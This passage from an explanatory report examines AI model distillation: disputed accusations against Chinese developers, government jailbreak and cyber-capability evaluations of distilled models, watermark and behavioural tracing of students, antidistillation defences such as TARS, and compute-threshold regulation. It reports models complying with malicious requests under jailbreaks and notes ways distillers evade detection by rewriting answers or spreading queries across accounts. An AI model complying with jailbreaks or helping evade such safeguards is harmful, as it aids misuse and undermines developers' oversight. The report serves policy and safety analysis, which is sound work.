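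The two sides also disagree about how much distillation has contributed to Chinese progress. The US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can make up for part, but probably not all, of a tenfold disadvantage in compute. It says strong reasoning usually also requires large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts. The estimate supports a large role for distillation, but other factors are likely to matter too.

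The accusers have commercial and political interests at stake. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and uses the same announcement to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China. Its account may still be true, but it is based on internet addresses, payment methods and other records that outsiders can't inspect. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, quotes an observer who argues that such beliefs are shaping US policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

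Some details in the agencies' advisory are also hard to reconcile. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. R1 had been available since January 2025, and GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came out after mid-2025. DeepSeek could have used them for later versions of V3, but not in the period the advisory gives. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released for anyone to download.

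Independent documents confirm that the practice is common. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to produce 10,750 training examples for a Qwen model. Openly published projects of this size are far smaller than the campaigns the agencies describe.

### Testing the safety claim

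Anthropic's announcement includes no test of a distilled model. The best evidence comes from government evaluations of the accused companies' models, which found that safeguards were weaker than in US models but not completely absent.

NIST, the US standards agency, tested DeepSeek's R1-0528 with a common jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. The model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for US reference models. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by CAISI, a center within NIST, reports that this later Chinese model refused most openly malicious cyber requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks to develop software exploits that had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions more often than the US models and less often than the other Chinese models.

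*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted offensive cyber tasks, but was much less capable than the best US models. In a simulated attack on a company network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest US models reached 28.5. It still completed the attack in one of ten attempts, so a model well behind the frontier can still be able to attack a small, weakly defended network.

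None of these evaluations shows what distillation contributed. In its safeguard tests of GLM-5.2, CAISI ran the US models with their developers' classifiers switched on, but ran the Chinese models from downloaded parameters on its own servers. Part of the difference between their results may therefore come from the classifiers, which a student model could not have inherited. The Chinese developers may also have spent less effort on safety training, which would weaken a model's refusals even without distillation.

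A fair test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with answers from Claude and the other with answers from people or an unrelated model. Researchers would then give both copies the same harmful requests. Budathoki and colleagues' comparison with ordinary training comes closest to this test. In two of three model families, the teacher made little difference.

The safety argument is stronger if it is about capability. CAISI points out that people who run a downloadable model themselves can remove its refusals. If distillation makes such a model more capable, it increases the harm a determined user could do, even if the model inherited every refusal from its teacher.

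### Tracing a student to its teacher

Anthropic traced its alleged distillers through their accounts. Account tracing shows who collected Claude's answers, but not which models were trained on them. Two other approaches examine the student model itself.

In the first, the owner hides a statistical pattern, called a watermark, in the teacher's text. A common design uses a secret key and the preceding tokens to split the vocabulary in half at each position, then slightly raises the probability of the tokens in one half. Readers don't notice, but a student trained on enough of this text may learn a weaker version of the same bias.

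Suppose the student picks a favored token 51% of the time, while a model that never saw the watermark does so 50% of the time. In 10,000 tokens, the owner would expect 5,100 favored tokens from the student and 5,000 from an unrelated model. Chance typically moves the count by about 50, so an unrelated model would reach 5,100 about 2% of the time. In 100,000 tokens, the expected difference grows to 1,000 but the typical variation only to 158, so an unrelated model would match the student's count less than once in a billion tests.

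These error rates assume that the tokens are independent, so the owner has to avoid counting the same phrase many times. The signal also weakens if the student's builder rewrites the answers with another model or mixes them with a lot of other text. A positive result shows only that watermarked text reached the student. Customers post chatbot answers online, so a developer who scrapes the web could pick up the watermark without having an account with the teacher's owner.

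In the second approach, which needs no watermark, investigators check whether the student and the suspected teacher behave more alike than unrelated models do. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) found a distinctive pattern in how an 8-billion-parameter student of R1 decides whether to refuse, and the same pattern in another R1 student built from a different model family. Shared patterns like this could help identify a common teacher.

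However, resemblance is weak evidence of distillation without a comparison. *Hiding in Plain Sight* (Hartman, Choraria and colleagues, 2026) measured which sentences a teacher and a student paid most attention to when reading the teacher's reasoning about math problems. The correlation between the two models' rankings was 0.78 after distillation, where 1 means identical rankings, but it was already 0.70 before the student learned anything from that teacher. An investigator who saw only the finished student couldn't have told how much of the agreement came from distillation.

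Even an accurate test would wrongly flag many models if investigators applied it widely. Suppose 500 of the roughly 100,000 Gemma variants had been trained on a particular company's answers, and a test detected 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. It would correctly identify 450 models and wrongly flag about 995. Such a test would be better for checking models that investigators already suspect because of other evidence, such as account records.

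### Making answers less useful for training

A company can make distillation harder by withholding its model's probabilities, which rules out the usual forms of soft and on-policy distillation. It can also hide or summarize the model's reasoning, but this is less reliable. Anthropic reports that DeepSeek asked Claude to reconstruct the reasoning behind finished answers, which produced new reasoning text to train on. Hartman and colleagues note that summaries can also introduce errors and leave out steps that users need in order to check an answer.

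Other defenses alter the teacher's text. Antidistillation sampling changes the teacher's token probabilities to make its text harder for a substitute student to learn from, in the hope that real students will struggle too. DOGe retrains the teacher's last layer for the same purpose. Hartman and colleagues found that both methods leave visible errors, such as repeated or nonsensical words, so a distiller can filter out the altered answers or request new ones.

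Their own method, TARS, deletes a few sentences from the teacher's finished reasoning. It targets sentences that strongly influence what follows, starting with those used for planning, expressing doubt or checking earlier work. It leaves the problem setup and final answer unchanged, and the remaining text is easier to read than with earlier defenses. Students with 1 to 3 billion parameters learned less from the edited reasoning than from the original. Deleting more sentences hinders the student more but makes the editing easier to detect.

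TARS may limit how well a student learns to reason, but it doesn't stop the student from learning facts, because the final answers are unchanged. It can also make the reasoning less informative for honest users. The US agencies recommend altering answers only for suspected distillers, so the only honest users affected would be those whom the company wrongly suspects. If a detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of a million customers, 1,000 of them would receive worse answers without knowing why.

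Limits on individual accounts may not stop a well-organized distiller either. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax could have obtained 100 billion tokens from Claude, which is about 7,700 tokens for each of its 13 million exchanges. Distilling R1 took only about 4 billion tokens, or roughly 520,000 exchanges of that length. Spread over 24,000 accounts, this is about 22 exchanges per account, no more than an ordinary customer might have in a week. A company would have to detect the coordination between accounts, which is why Anthropic and the agencies recommend that companies share information.

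### Why compute thresholds can miss capable students

Some regulations use the computation spent on training to decide which models need oversight. The European Commission, for example, sets its threshold for general-purpose models at 10²³ operations. Distillation can produce a capable model with far less new computation than this.

Take R1's 32-billion-parameter student, which scored within three percentage points of R1 on MATH. Besides the usual six operations per parameter for each training token, the estimate includes two for each token the teacher writes:

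- Training the student on 4 billion tokens takes 6 × 32 billion × 4 billion, or about 7.7 × 10²⁰ operations.
- Writing those tokens takes R1 about 2 × 37 billion × 4 billion, or 3.0 × 10²⁰ operations.
- The total is about 1.1 × 10²¹, or 1% of the threshold.

Epoch AI estimates that training R1 itself took 4 × 10²⁴ operations, nearly 4,000 times as much. The total also leaves out the pre-training of the Qwen model that became the student. That pre-training alone took far more than 10²³ operations, so a rule that counts all the computation behind a model would cover this student, but one that counts only the latest stage would not.

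EU guidelines appear to take the broader approach. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025), developers of distilled versions must count the operations used to create the original model. Under that reading, even He and colleagues' one-billion-parameter students could qualify as general-purpose models, although their own training used only a quarter of the threshold. The rule is easy to apply when a company distills its own model, but it is less clear whether a student trained on a competitor's answers is a "version" of the competitor's model. The calculation is also impossible if nobody knows which model was the teacher or how much compute its training used.

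Under a second rule, described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Distilling R1 into the Qwen model took far less compute than that, so a small company that did the same might have no provider duties. This threshold spares most small developers from regulation, but it also means that a modification can greatly change a model's abilities without changing its legal status.

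Higher thresholds have the same weakness. The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, and even R1 is below that. Anthropic has disclosed that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 used no more than 10²⁶ operations. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) considers this bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. If frontier models need less computation than regulators assumed, the student models trained from them need even less.

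AI companies have discussed a different measure, pretraining loss, which is a model's error in predicting text before later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree not to cross certain levels until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the measure doesn't depend on later reinforcement learning. The measure would also miss most distillation of the kind DeepSeek used for R1's students, which adds skills after pretraining and leaves the earlier measurement unchanged.

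### Testing students and recording their teachers

Testing a student directly avoids these problems, because the result doesn't depend on how it acquired an ability. For a model that anyone can download, the test should include what a skilled user could make it do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI deliberately increased the biological capabilities of its gpt-oss models before releasing them, and compared the results with other available models. The company gave extra weight to how much harm a release would add, since it would have few ways to intervene afterward.

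If developers measure only the harm a new model adds, each release raises the baseline for the next, so a series of small increases could add up to a large one without any single model failing the test. A fixed limit on dangerous capability would prevent this, but could also block a model that adds nothing to what people can already download.

Testing every student would be too expensive. Even at $1,000 per model, testing 100,000 Gemma variants would cost $100 million, and most of them have few users or differ only slightly from the original. Regulators could require full tests only for widely used students and those that score highly on a cheap screening test. The screening should cover skills as well as dangerous facts, because a model that lacks the facts can get them from a document.

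Recording a student's teachers takes much less work. The record would list each teacher and its version, the kind of data it supplied, and any safety training that followed. If someone later found a hidden trait or a memorized address in a teacher, developers could use the record to find which students to check. The EU's disclosure rules already require some of this from providers of general-purpose models. But a developer may not know which models wrote the text it scraped from the web, and a developer who broke a competitor's terms by using its model as a teacher has good reason to leave that model out.

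Restricting access to probabilities and reasoning text would hurt open researchers the most. Many of the experiments on memorization and hidden traits needed a teacher's full probabilities, which researchers could get only because they could run the teacher themselves. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* notes that safety research relies heavily on openly available distilled models, though the paper's findings suggest that results from these models may not apply to others. Companies could give vetted researchers more access than ordinary customers, but the companies would then decide who can study their models.

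Broad rules would also cost small developers proportionally more than large companies. A company that distills its own model already knows the teacher's training compute and safety results, and can spread the cost of testing over millions of customers. A small developer building a medical or translation model has neither advantage. Regulators could reduce the difference by requiring the owners of widely used teachers to publish this information once, so that developers of student models could cite it. Those developers would still have to test their students' refusals, because a teacher's results don't show whether its refusals carried over to the student.
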